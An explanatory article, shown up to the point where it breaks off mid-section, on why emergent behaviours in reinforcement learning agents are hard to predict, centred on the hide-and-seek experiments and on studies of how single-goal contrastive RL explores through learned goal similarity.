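# Why emergent behaviours in reinforcement learning agents are hard to predict, and what this means for using them safely

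## What is emergent behaviour in reinforcement learning, and what would it mean to predict it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually receives a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Its designers write the learning procedure and choose the reward, but the behaviour itself develops during training. Sometimes training produces skills, plans or ways of searching that nobody programmed or directly rewarded. Researchers call these emergent behaviours.

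In a well-known example from 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The arena held walls, movable boxes and ramps, and agents could grab objects and lock them in place. Before each round, the seekers stood frozen for a while, which gave the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena. The hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of the seekers' line of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them; the seekers earned the opposite. A penalty kept agents from straying too far outside the play area. OpenAI noted that the agents had no direct incentive to touch objects or explore.

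At first the seekers chased and the hiders fled. Then the hiders learned to move boxes into the doorways and shut themselves in. The seekers learned to push a ramp against the wall and climb over it, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps out of reach before the round began. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports that the researchers thought this would be the last stage. But hundreds of millions of rounds into training, the seekers began to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The simulated physics let an agent propel itself while holding the box beneath it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before the seekers could move.

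OpenAI attributes these strategies to competition, since each new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve. Every step makes sense in hindsight. For example, the hiders are rewarded for staying out of sight, and a sealed room keeps them hidden. But the researchers did not expect the box ride, even though they had chosen the reward and built the physics. In another version of the environment, they expected the hiders to build one large fort, but the hiders trapped the seekers instead.

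### The vocabulary, on a small maze

In a maze of 25 squares, with a start in one corner and an exit in the opposite one, the *state* is the square the agent is on. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A table could hold the policy for a maze this small, but in most current work the policy is a neural network. The *reward* might be 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one attempt, from the start until the agent reaches the exit or runs out of time.

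The agent's aim is to maximise its expected return, the sum of its rewards over time. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write the return for a task without a fixed end as

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, an agent that reaches the exit on its eighth move, the fewest that a five-by-five maze allows, has a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. If it gets there on its twentieth move, the return is about 0.14.

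Many agents also have a *critic*, a learned part that scores how well an action serves the goal. On a square next to the exit, an accurate critic would give the move into the exit a score of 1. It would give the move away from the exit 0.81, because the agent would need two further moves to return and exit. Networks do these calculations on a *representation*, a list of numbers (a vector) that encodes a state or a state together with an action. Training sets these numbers, and whether two squares end up with similar vectors depends on which vectors the training procedure makes more or less alike.

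The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting values of the network. Two runs with the same maze, reward and learning procedure but different seeds may produce agents that take different routes.

### How designers make an agent explore

An agent in the maze has to gather its own training data. If it always repeats the best route it has found so far, which is called exploitation, it may never discover a shorter one. Exploration means trying unfamiliar squares, which gives up some reward in the meantime. Designers have several standard ways to make an agent explore.

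The simplest way to make an agent explore is to add random actions. This works when success is only a few moves away but fails badly otherwise. Suppose that only one sequence of twenty moves leads to the exit before time runs out. An agent that picks among four moves at random will find that sequence about once in 1.1 trillion attempts.

Optimism is a more directed way to explore. In *R-max*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) proposed and analysed R-MAX, an algorithm in which the agent starts with a model that assumes every action in every state earns the maximum possible reward. The agent plans using this model, which tends to lead it to whatever it has not yet tried. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the assumption with what it observed.

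*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) studies a version of posterior sampling in which the agent keeps a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one environment at random from this distribution and follows the policy that would be best there.

A curiosity bonus rewards the agent for encountering things it cannot yet predict. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) set the bonus equal to the agent's error in predicting the consequences of its actions. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on such a bonus alone in 54 standard test environments. The agents achieved surprisingly good game scores, though the method had problems where the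 environment was random.

In all these methods, the designers know why the agent explores because they built in the cause. Such a cause is a *driver* of the behaviour, meaning something in the learning rule, the data or the network that produces the behaviour and whose removal would end it. The second condition is not enough by itself, since cutting the power would end every behaviour.

Knowing what drives an agent to explore still leaves much of its behaviour hard to predict. OpenAI placed agents in the hide-and-seek environment and gave them a bonus for reaching states they had rarely visited. These agents moved objects about with no apparent direction and built nothing like the shelters that competing agents had built.

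### Unrewarded, sudden and surprising

Researchers use the word "emergent" for at least three properties, and a behaviour can have one of them without the others.

A behaviour is emergent in the *unrewarded* sense if nobody programmed it or directly rewarded it. For example, the agents in *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026) search for targets they cannot see, but an agent that has just collected a target is visibly marked as successful for a short time. When given a wider field of view, the agents switched from searching alone to searching collectively, and they clustered in space. Models of flocking often reward agents for matching their neighbours' velocity, but the objective for these agents contained no term for grouping.

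These behaviours were "unrewarded" only in the sense that the agents received no reward for the clustering or the shelters themselves. Clustering still helped the foraging agents to find food, just as shelters helped the hiders to hide. A harder case is single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning (SGCRL), an algorithm that always tries to reach one difficult goal and receives no reward at all.

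A behaviour is emergent in the *sudden* sense if it is absent for much of training and then appears within a short stretch. Much of the argument about emergence in large language models concerns suddenness, particularly whether the reported jumps are real or come from the way people measure them. A behaviour can appear suddenly even when it is exactly what the designers rewarded and expected. For example, an agent in the maze may fail for a thousand episodes, reach the exit once by chance, and succeed nearly every time from then on.

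The third sense is *surprise*. The survey of definitions in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) connects emergence with the novelty of an event and the observer's surprise. The survey reports the resulting view that predicting emergence is a contradiction and that one can only run the system and find out. If surprise is part of the definition, emergent behaviour is unpredictable whatever agents are like, because a behaviour would stop being emergent once somebody foresaw it. The same behaviour could also be emergent for a newcomer but not for an expert. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the word to strategies that designers neither encoded nor anticipated, without assuming any abrupt change. They also note that an unexpected strategy may still be acceptable.

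In hide-and-seek, the use of ramps was emergent in the sense of being unrewarded, but not in the sense of being surprising. The designers had supplied the ramps and expected the defence against them to be the last stage, so they can hardly have been surprised that agents used them. Riding on boxes was both unrewarded and surprising. If emergence means unrewarded behaviour, whether anyone can predict it is an open question that evidence can help answer.

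### Whether, when and in what form

A prediction here is a statement made before a training run that the run's results could prove wrong. An explanation given afterwards does not count, even if it is convincing. One can predict whether an emergent behaviour will appear, when in training it will appear, and what form it will take.

The grades are less clear-cut in practice. In OpenAI's experiments, whether the hiders learned to defend against ramps depended on the batch size, the amount of experience that goes into each update of the network. With batches of 8,000 and 16,000, the agents never learned ramp defence in the episodes allotted to them. With batches of 32,000 or more they did, and the number of episodes they needed did not depend much on the size. The game, the reward and the network were the same throughout, and batch size has no visible connection to ramps. A forecast of whether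 a behaviour will emerge therefore means little unless it states how much training it allows for and under which settings.

The form a behaviour will take is the hardest thing to predict about it. Someone might have predicted correctly that hiders would use boxes for protection, and even roughly when, but expected a fort where the agents built a trap. Form matters most to a person who has to stand next to a robot. Knowing that the robot will explore its workspace thoroughly within a week is little comfort if nobody can tell whether it will nudge objects or throw them.

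Brafman and Tennenholtz's guarantee for R-MAX is an example of a good forecast. They prove that an agent following the best policy in its optimistic model will either earn close to the best achievable reward or, with sufficiently high probability, learn something new. It follows that, for any chosen error ε and failure probability δ, the agent will, with probability at least 1 − δ, attain an expected return within 2ε of the best achievable by policies whose average reward settles near its long-run value within time T. The number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

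That predicts whether the agent will explore enough and sets an upper limit on when it will have done so. It mostly leaves open what form the exploration will take, since the order in which the agent tries the squares depends on the maze. The proof also assumes that the agent always recognises which state it is in, that the maximum reward is known, and that the states form a finite list short enough to work through. The last assumption fails for a robot that sees the world through a camera.

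### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about all this appears in compact form in Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They write that without understanding what drives behaviour, "we cannot reliably predict when, how, or why" exploration strategies will emerge, and that this limits safe and reliable use. They say it in one sentence, on the way to an analysis of SGCRL. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

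1. Agents acquire behaviours that nobody rewarded or programmed.
2. The visible ingredients of training (the objective, the architecture of the network and the task) have not let experts foresee these behaviours.
3. A reliable forecast for a new setting requires knowledge of the driver.
4. Safe use requires a forecast of what the agent will try.

The claim is only that some agents acquire such behaviours. Most behaviour need not be emergent, and emergent behaviour need not be clever or dangerous. Besides skills learned without reward, Bastankhah and colleagues cite agents that learn to plan without a model of their world, and agents that explore open-ended environments in sophisticated ways.

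The premise about visible ingredients describes experts' record so far, so finding a better method tomorrow would not make it false. That record includes the hide-and-seek team's mistaken belief about the last stage. It also includes Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), who introduced SGCRL in *A Single Goal is All You Need* and had at first thought that it should work poorly. It is also hard to know which ingredient is responsible for an emergent property. Bastankhah and colleagues dispute the common view that model size is responsible. They argue that even small networks learn hierarchies of features, and that word representations can support analogies because of the training objective, not the architecture.

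The premise about drivers is much stronger, and it would be easier to defend with *benefits from* in place of *requires*. It is most appealing when the setting changes. Suppose two agents have searched a hundred static mazes equally well, one with a bonus for reaching squares it has rarely visited and the other with a bonus for encountering anything it fails to predict. Their records are identical, so an observer with only the records would expect them to keep behaving alike. If a screen of random flicker is then added to one wall, the agent that counts its visits will treat the square in front of the screen like any other. The agent with the prediction bonus may stay there indefinitely, because the flicker never becomes predictable. Pathak and colleagues designed their version of this bonus to ignore whatever cannot affect the agent, so an agent using it might also walk past. An observer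 who knew the drivers could have foreseen the difference. Whether forecasters always need such knowledge, or can often manage with enough past runs, is an empirical question.

The last premise covers two periods. During training, an exploring agent carries out the actions it tries. Amin and colleagues warn that random exploration can repeatedly select unsafe actions, which matters most for physical robots. After training, the concern is what the finished policy will do in situations its designers never tested. In either period, designers can limit what the agent is able to do instead of forecasting what it will try. OpenAI's penalty for leaving the play area was a mild restriction of this kind. The premise holds only to the extent that such limits are inadequate, which will differ between a simulated arena and a hospital ward.

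Bastankhah and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the drivers *limits* safe use, which takes less evidence to support than the claim that it rules safe use out. Their conclusion could stand even if forecasts made without a known driver were worse but not worthless. The argument also needs less evidence because it claims only that knowing the driver is necessary for a reliable forecast, not that it is sufficient. Someone could find the driver of a behaviour, confirm it by removing it, and still be wrong about the form the behaviour takes in the next environment.

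## What happened when an agent was given one goal and no reward?

Liu and colleagues had chosen SGCRL's objective, network and tasks before they ran it, but they still expected the algorithm to explore badly. Their experiment therefore tests the premise that knowing these design choices has not let experts predict emergent behaviour.

The agent in the experiment is given one goal state to reach, such as a block's position in the correct bin. It gets no reward for making progress and sees no demonstrations. Designers usually help such an agent, for example by writing a dense reward, which grows as the agent gets closer to the goal, or by supplying easier goals for it to practise on. Both take effort. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a chemist who wants an agent to make one particular molecule would first have to write down several easier ones.

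### How the algorithm works

SGCRL makes one change to contrastive reinforcement learning, an earlier algorithm for agents that pursue many goals. The policy takes the current state and a goal as inputs, and the critic computes its scores with two networks. One network turns a state s and an action a into a vector φ(s, a), and the other turns a possible future state f into a vector ψ(f). The score is their inner product, φ(s, a)·ψ(f), which is calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

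After collecting 10,000 steps of random experience, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run one episode in which the policy aims for the single hard goal.
2. Store the episode in a memory called the replay buffer.
3. Update the critic's two networks on samples from the buffer.
4. Update the policy so that it favours actions with high scores.

The earlier algorithm aims for a range of goals, which a person has to supply. SGCRL aims for the same goal in every episode.

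To train the critic, the algorithm draws a state and an action from the buffer, along with a state f₁ that came later in the same episode. It mixes f₁ with future states from other samples, f₂ to f_N, and trains the critic to pick out f₁. Apart from a small penalty that keeps the scores in check, training maximises the average of

log [ exp(φ(s, a)·ψ(f₁)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(s, a)·ψ(fⱼ)) ]

Suppose the critic gives the true future a score of 2 and two other candidates a score of 0. The fraction is e²/(e² + 1 + 1), or about 0.79. Training pushes the fraction towards 1 by moving φ(s, a) closer to ψ(f₁) and away from the other two vectors. In a fully trained critic, the score is the logarithm of the ratio between how likely the agent is to visit f after this action and how common f is in general. A score of 0 means the action makes no difference to how likely f is, and 0.69 means it makes f twice as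 likely.

The agent only ever aims for one goal, but the policy update uses many, which the algorithm takes from states the agent reached. Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, explain the benefit of relabelling experience in hindsight: an agent that aims for the bin but knocks the block into a corner has still produced a good example of how to get a block into a corner.

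"No reward" is a loose description, because the agent still has a formal objective. It must maximise the time it spends at the goal, with later time counting for less. When the states form a discrete set, this is equivalent to a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The designers therefore asked for the agent to reach the goal, and the emergent behaviours are those it learns on the way there, such as pushing, grasping and searching, which the objective does not include.

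### Why the researchers expected it to fail

Until the agent reaches the goal, the critic never trains on the goal as a future state. It still produces a score for the goal, but that score isn't based on any experience of it. Liu and colleagues expected these scores to be "bogus values" that could not train a policy.

They also saw nothing in the algorithm that would drive exploration, since it has no curiosity bonus and does not start from optimistic assumptions about untried actions. Practising on a range of goals, from easy to hard, seemed much better because an agent could master the easy ones and build on them.

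Liu and colleagues reported these expectations together with the results, so the expectations are weaker evidence than a forecast recorded in advance. But the study's design fits their account. They compared SGCRL with a version that practised on human-designed goals of varying difficulty, and called that version an "oracle", a word researchers normally use for a method with an unfair advantage.

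### The results

Three of the tasks used a simulated robot arm, which had to move a block from one bin to another, put a lid on a box, or insert a peg into a hole. In the fourth task, the agent had to find its way through a spiral maze. Liu and colleagues ran every experiment with five random seeds. They counted an episode as a success if the agent came close enough to the goal at any point, but SGCRL did not use this signal.

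To measure how hard the tasks were, they also ran a policy that chose its actions at random. It never succeeded.

| Task | Random policy: episodes without any success | SGCRL: episodes to first success (average over seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Block into bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Peg into hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

If a policy fails 600,000 times in a row, one can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than once in about 200,000 episodes. SGCRL's first successes came far too early to be luck at that rate, so the agent must have been searching usefully for thousands of episodes before it first reached the goal.

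SGCRL also reached considerably higher success rates than the "oracle" on all four tasks. To check that the oracle worked, Liu and colleagues gave SGCRL an easy goal in the maze, close to the start. The two versions then learned at a similar pace, and both reached the goal every time within 500,000 steps. The difference between them seems to come from the difficulty of the goal.

### Skills before success

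Liu and colleagues saved copies of the agent at regular intervals and watched what each copy did. In all three arm tasks, the agent first learned to move its hand to different places. It then learned to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up and carry it. Some of these skills depend on others, since an arm must be able to reach a block before it can lift one.

Other behaviour had no obvious connection to the goal. The agent punched the lid of the box so that it flipped over, knocked the peg against the box, and pushed the block far away in an arbitrary direction. Someone reasoning backwards from the goal could have predicted grasping, but probably not the punching.

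The order of the skills is largely the researchers' interpretation of what they watched, but they also measured a corresponding change in the lid task. They shifted one part of the state slightly, such as the lid's height, and measured how far the vector φ(s, a) moved. The vector was more sensitive to the lid's position on the table early in training and to its height later. The agent can change the height only by lifting the lid.

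Exploration slowed once the agent began to succeed. Liu and colleagues divided the workspace into a fine grid and counted how many different cells the object had visited since the start of training. The count levelled off early in the lid and peg tasks, where the agent succeeded early, but kept climbing until near the end of training in the bin task, where reliable success took longer. Any such count tends to level off eventually because the number of cells is limited, but that limit does not explain the difference in timing between tasks. Many exploration methods need a schedule for reducing exploration, but SGCRL has none.

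With further training, the agent learned to recover from mistakes, such as by picking up the peg again after dropping it. Liu and colleagues also moved the peg or the lid by up to five centimetres along each axis, either at the start of an episode or partway through. SGCRL did better than the version with many goals in three of these four tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because it had encountered a wider range of situations while exploring.

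### Different seeds, different strategies

The agents from all five seeds solved the arm tasks, but in different ways. In the bin task, one agent pushed the block flush against the wall of its bin and flicked it into the other bin. Another tended to grasp the block, lift it and gently drop it in. A third used either strategy, depending on whether the block started near the wall.

These agents had the same objective, network and task. After seeing a few runs, an observer could have predicted with some confidence that an agent trained with a new seed would also get the block into the bin, but not whether the arm would flick it or lift it.

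Five seeds are enough to show that the strategies vary, but too few to estimate how often each one occurs. With more runs, researchers might be able to forecast, for example, what share of agents will flick, but they still couldn't tell before training which agents would do so.

### What the comparisons rule out

Liu and colleagues tried to find out which parts of SGCRL were responsible. They began by giving other algorithms the same single goal:

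- **Soft actor-critic (SAC)** is a widely used algorithm that maximises reward while keeping the agent's actions somewhat random. Liu and colleagues tested it with a reward of 1 near the goal and 0 elsewhere, and separately with a dense reward.
- **Hindsight experience replay (HER)** relabels failed attempts as successful attempts to reach wherever the agent ended up. They added it to SAC with the simple reward.
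- **Reinforcement learning with imagined subgoals (RIS)** trains an additional policy to propose a subgoal about halfway to the final goal.

These methods rarely reached the goal, except for RIS in the spiral maze. SAC's dense reward rose during training, so the agent was learning something without completing the task.

The failures help narrow down the cause of SGCRL's exploration. SGCRL's policy objective encourages some randomness, but so does SAC's, so randomness alone cannot explain the exploration. SGCRL also learns from goals it reached by accident, but SAC with HER does this too and still failed.

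The result for RIS is less surprising. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals* (Chane-Sane, Schmid and Laptev, 2021) introduced RIS, which uses subgoals to make a policy easier to learn, and left better exploration to future work. None of the baselines used a curiosity bonus or counted visits to states, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that SGCRL is the best exploration method.

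Overfitting was another possible explanation, but two results count against it. An agent that always aims for one goal might use its whole network for that goal and so do well when tested on it. If so, training the policy on that goal alone should help even more, but when Liu and colleagues tried this in the bin task, performance got worse. They also found that SGCRL agents could reach many of the easier goals that the "oracle" had practised on, especially in the lid and peg tasks. An agent that had learned only one route to one goal should have struggled with these.

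### The clue in the critic

In the most informative test, Liu and colleagues replaced the critic's two networks with a single network, called a monolithic critic, which takes the state, action and goal together and returns a score. This critic has no separate vectors for actions and goals. In the bin and lid tasks, aiming for a single goal had worked better than practising on many goals, but with the monolithic critic it did worse.

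In this test, the monolithic critic needed so much memory that Liu and colleagues cut the batch size, the number of samples in each update, from 256 to 32. In contrastive learning, a smaller batch also gives the critic fewer wrong answers to rule out, which could itself harm learning. Both versions with the monolithic critic used the smaller batch, so comparing them with each other is fair, but comparing them with the original SGCRL is less reliable.

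In their 2024 preprint, Liu and colleagues wrote that the result suggests the representations drive exploration. In the version published in 2025, they wrote more cautiously that the representations "could be important" in driving it.

Later work gives the clue some support. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) used contrastive learning to reward an agent for visiting states whose futures are hard to predict. Their method also did poorly with a monolithic critic. But exploration has different causes in the two algorithms, so this result does not show how SGCRL works.

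Liu and colleagues also took a critic from the bin task before the agent's first success and measured the length of its representation vector ψ for many positions of the hand and block. The vectors were longer at the walls and floor of the bin, which the arm cannot pass through. The critic had therefore already learned part of the environment's layout. This might help explain why the agent could learn useful skills so early, but it does not explain why the agent kept trying new things.

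Liu and colleagues named the lack of a theoretical explanation as the main limitation of their work, and wrote that the precise way in which representations drive exploration "remains unclear". They wanted an explanation partly because it might show how to adapt the method to problems that have a reward, or that have no single goal.

They found that SGCRL lost its advantage without separate representations, but could not explain how those representations produced the exploration. In October 2025, Bastankhah and colleagues, including Liu and Eysenbach, still described the mechanism as unknown when they set out to find it.

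## What made that agent explore?

Bastankhah and colleagues trace SGCRL's exploration to *goal similarity*, the inner product of a state's vector ψ(s) and the goal's vector ψ(g). The agent heads for states with high goal similarity. If it does not find the goal there, training lowers the goal similarity of the states it passed through, so another part of the environment becomes more attractive. This continues until the agent reaches the goal. Training then raises goal similarity along the successful path, and the agent starts taking that path again.

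The researchers borrowed their method from cognitive science. They first worked out mathematically what the agent is in effect maximising. Then they built a much simpler model that still explored, and intervened on agents to see whether their behaviour changed as the theory predicted.

### The loss and the policy

Liu and colleagues trained their critic to start from an action and pick out the future that followed it. Bastankhah and colleagues write the loss the other way round, so that the critic starts from a future state and picks out the state and action that led to it. Take a batch of N examples, where fᵢ is a state that the agent reached some time after taking action aᵢ in state sᵢ. The loss is

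L = −Σᵢ log [ exp(φ(sᵢ, aᵢ)·ψ(fᵢ)) / Σₖ exp(φ(sₖ, aₖ)·ψ(fᵢ)) ]

Training makes L smaller by raising the inner products of matched pairs and lowering those of unmatched pairs. In the analysed version, the algorithm also rescales every vector to length 1 after each update. The inner product of two vectors then depends only on their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

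When the agent has a limited set of actions to choose from, its policy is a softmax, a standard formula for turning scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(φ(s, a)·ψ(g) / τ) / Σ_b exp(φ(s, b)·ψ(g) / τ)

The sum runs over all available actions b. The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Suppose an agent can move to one of two states, with invented goal similarities of 0.9 and 0.2, and uses these as its scores. At a temperature of 0.5, it is e^(0.7/0.5), or about 4.1, times as likely to pick the first state as the second, so it picks the first about 80% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, it would pick the first more than 99.9% of the time.

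### Goal similarity acts as a reward

SGCRL receives no reward, but according to Theorem 1 it acts much as if it did. The theorem assumes that the vector for a state and action equals the average vector of the states that follow, with later states counting for less. Replacing φ(s, a) with this average gives

φ(s, a)·ψ(g) = (1 − γ) · E[ ψ(s₀)·ψ(g) + γ ψ(s₁)·ψ(g) + γ² ψ(s₂)·ψ(g) + … ]

where s₀ is the current state, s₁ the next one, and E stands for the average over what might happen. Apart from the constant 1 − γ, the right-hand side is an ordinary discounted return in which the reward at each step is the goal similarity of the current state. An agent that favours actions with high scores is therefore maximising its discounted goal similarity. The policy's preference for some randomness comes on top of this.

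The agent can therefore accept a worse state now for better ones later. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the agent is in a state with a goal similarity of 0.5. If it stays there, its score is 0.5. If it passes through a state with a similarity of 0.2 and then remains in a region where the similarity is 0.9, its score is about 0.80. It will usually choose the second option, even though the first step looks like a move away from the goal.

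Unlike an ordinary reward, which stays the same throughout training, goal similarity changes whenever the critic updates its vectors. The agent's own experience therefore keeps changing the reward it is trying to maximise.

Two special cases support the theorem's assumption. In one, the agent's trajectories share no states or actions, and training eventually gives all the matched vectors on a trajectory the same direction. In the other, the vectors end up spread evenly over a sphere with many dimensions. The average future vector then points in the same direction as φ(s, a) but is only about 0.016 times as long for the 64-number vectors in standard SGCRL. The shorter length does not change which action scores highest.

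Both cases describe a critic that has finished training. The agent explores earlier, when the vectors are still moving and may be bunched together, so Theorem 1 is at best an approximation during the period it is supposed to explain. Experiments are needed to test whether the approximation is good enough.

### Why visited states stop resembling the goal

Theorem 1 does not explain why the agent does not settle in the first region that resembles the goal. Theorem 2 explains this for an agent collecting data in a part of the environment where the goal is absent. In the theorem, the goal's vector is a fixed direction z. Each of the other vectors starts as a shared component along z plus its own random noise, so all states initially resemble the goal equally. If the vectors have many entries, the batches are large and the updates are small, then with high probability training removes the shared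 component completely, and every state in the data ends up with a goal similarity of 0.

A small invented example shows why the loss favours this. Take ten matched pairs, and let both members of pair i have the vector

c·z + √(1 − c²)·eᵢ

where the directions e₁ to e₁₀ are orthogonal to z and to each other. The number c is the goal similarity of all ten pairs. Each vector has length 1, so matched vectors have an inner product of 1 whatever c is. Unmatched vectors have an inner product of c², because they share only their component along z.

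| Goal similarity c | Inner product of unmatched pairs | Average loss per pair | Probability the critic gives the true match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.13 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.66 | 19% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.46 | 23% |

When c is 0.9, the critic barely does better than a random guess, which would be right 10% of the time. The shared component takes up most of each vector's length but doesn't help the critic tell the pairs apart. Training can reduce the loss by shifting that length into the directions in which the vectors differ.

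The proof of Theorem 2 shows how this happens. Each update moves a vector towards its matched partner and away from a weighted average of all the partners. All the partners have the same component along z, so it cancels out and the update doesn't change the vector's own component along z. But the update makes the vector longer in other directions, and rescaling it to length 1 then shrinks all its components, so repeated updates reduce the component along z to 0. For example, if a vector has a component of 0.9 along z and an update stretches it to length 1.05, rescaling reduces that component to about 0.86.

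In the earlier example of two states, suppose the agent keeps visiting the first state without finding the goal, and that state's goal similarity falls from 0.9 to 0. The second state still has a similarity of 0.2. At the same temperature, the agent now picks the second state about 60% of the time, even though it gets no bonus for novelty.

The fall in goal similarity depends on the rescaling, which Liu and colleagues did not use. Their critic's vectors could grow to any length, so the proof does not cover the agent that learned to move blocks and pegs. Their loss included a small penalty on high scores. This may also discourage a component that raises every score at once, but Theorem 2 does not account for the penalty.

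The theorem also assumes more dimensions than the simple model described below has. In the theorem's end state, every unmatched pair of vectors is orthogonal. The model gives each state a vector of 16 numbers, and at most 16 such vectors can all be orthogonal to each other. Its smallest puzzle has 27 states, so the model can only approach the theorem's result.

The symmetry assumption fails most plainly. Theorem 2 assumes that all the states in the data start out equally similar to the goal and are used in training together. A real agent begins in one place and adds new states to its memory as it finds them. Bastankhah and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the guarantee. They argue that the trend still holds and may even get stronger, because newly visited states still resemble the goal and the critic can distinguish older states from new ones by moving the older ones further from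 the goal.

Neither theorem covers what happens once the agent succeeds. From then on, the training data can pair the states on the successful path with the goal they led to. Contrastive training pulls the vectors of each pair together, which should raise those states' goal similarity. On their project page, Bastankhah and colleagues describe the observed rise as slight, but it is enough to bring the agent back.

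### The same behaviour without a neural network

Neural networks generalise, so an update for one state also changes the output for similar states. That could have been the real source of SGCRL's exploration. To test this, Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the networks with a list that stored a separate vector for each state. Each vector started as the same random vector plus a little noise. They also told the agent which state each action would lead to, so it did not have to learn this.

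They tested this model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks there are 27 possible arrangements. Even without the random warm-up period of standard SGCRL, the agent explored effectively and learned to solve the puzzle.

Bastankhah and colleagues measured the correlation between how often the agent visited a state and how similar that state was to the goal. Before the agent reached the goal, the correlation became negative, so the agent tended to visit states more often when they were less like the goal. After it reached the goal, the correlation became positive. The same pattern appeared with four and five disks.

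They then removed the vectors as well, replacing them with a table that held one number for the similarity of each pair of states. They updated these numbers with the same contrastive loss. The agent needed roughly 100 times more samples to find the goal, and its success rate stayed low.

The likely reason is that the table's entries for the goal change only when the goal appears in the training data. Until the agent reaches the goal, those entries are the "bogus values" that Liu and colleagues had expected. With vectors, each visit to a state changes that state's vector, and therefore its inner product with the goal's vector. An agent can therefore learn that a place does not resemble the goal without having seen the goal.

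Bastankhah and colleagues conclude that the exploration comes from contrastive learning with *low-rank* representations, not from neural networks. A table of similarities is low-rank if it can be computed from vectors with fewer entries than there are states, so its numbers cannot all vary independently. They make the same claim in the October 2025 preprint and in the abstract published at ICLR in 2026.

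The experiment supports well the claim that exploration doesn't require a neural network, since the agent explored without one. It is less clear that exploration depends on low rank. Replacing vectors with a table removes the limit on rank, but it also removes the sharing by which a visit to one state can change that state's similarity to the goal. Theorem 2 requires both the sharing and vectors of fixed length, and its proof works best when the vectors have very many entries. Testing an agent with vectors long enough to produce any table of similarities would help show whether the low rank or the sharing matters.

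### Watching goal similarity fall

Bastankhah and colleagues ran a second set of experiments in a maze of four connected rooms. In one experiment, they gave the simple agent an imaginary goal, a random vector that did not match any place in the maze. They projected the vectors of all the states into three dimensions, with the goal at the top of a sphere. At first the state vectors clustered near the top. Over time they drifted down to the equator, where goal similarity is 0, while those from the same room stayed close together. Vectors from the bottom-left room, which the agent visited first, were the first to move away from the goal, and those from the top-right room, which it reached last, were the last.

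The agent in that experiment chose its own path, so its choices and its representations could influence each other. To isolate the effect of visiting a state, the researchers ran standard SGCRL, with its neural networks, on trajectories that always went in one compass direction. Goal similarity started high for all states, then fell along the paths in the data, even though the policy had not chosen those paths. The simple model's optimism came from starting vectors that the researchers had chosen, but the networks showed a similar starting pattern without that choice.

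They saw the same fall in the robot arm's bin task, but there they only observed it and did not intervene.

### Changing where the agent goes

If goal similarity drives the agent, the agent should follow it even when that leads away from the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this by moving the agent's starting position closer to the goal at several points in training. The agent went to the closest region with high goal similarity, even when a shorter path led directly to the goal.

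They also changed the representations themselves. They set the vectors for a patch of floor in the top-right room equal to the goal's vector. The agent visited that room far more than it did in the unmodified maze. Even when it reached the real goal, it often detoured through the patch. When they instead gave all the states in one room the opposite of the goal's vector, the agent avoided that room.

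These interventions are the best evidence that goal similarity helps drive the behaviour. A correlation between visits and goal similarity might arise only because visiting a state changes its vector, even if the vectors don't affect where the agent goes. In the patch experiment, the researchers changed the vectors first, and the agent's movements changed afterwards. The lookup table experiment came close to testing whether the behaviour depends on goal similarity, since removing the vectors removed most of the efficient exploration.

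The agent also responds to a blend of goals. In another experiment with the simple model, Bastankhah and colleagues placed two goals in the top-right room, averaged their vectors and rescaled the result to length 1. The agent reached both goals about equally often, and in many episodes it visited one and then the other. When given only the right-hand goal, it took a route that did not pass the left-hand one, so it had not been reaching the left-hand goal by accident.

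### Why a single goal helps

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, aiming for one hard goal worked better than practising on goals that people chose. The theory suggests this is because an agent that always aims for the same goal leaves a region once it stops resembling that goal. The contrast with newly found states then makes that region resemble the goal even less. An agent that keeps changing its goal also keeps returning to places that do not resemble the final goal.

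Bastankhah and colleagues compared the two strategies in the four rooms, again with an imaginary goal. One agent always aimed for the vector z. The other aimed for a new random vector in each episode. Most states began close to z, but those in two small patches, in the top-left and bottom-right rooms, began orthogonal to it.

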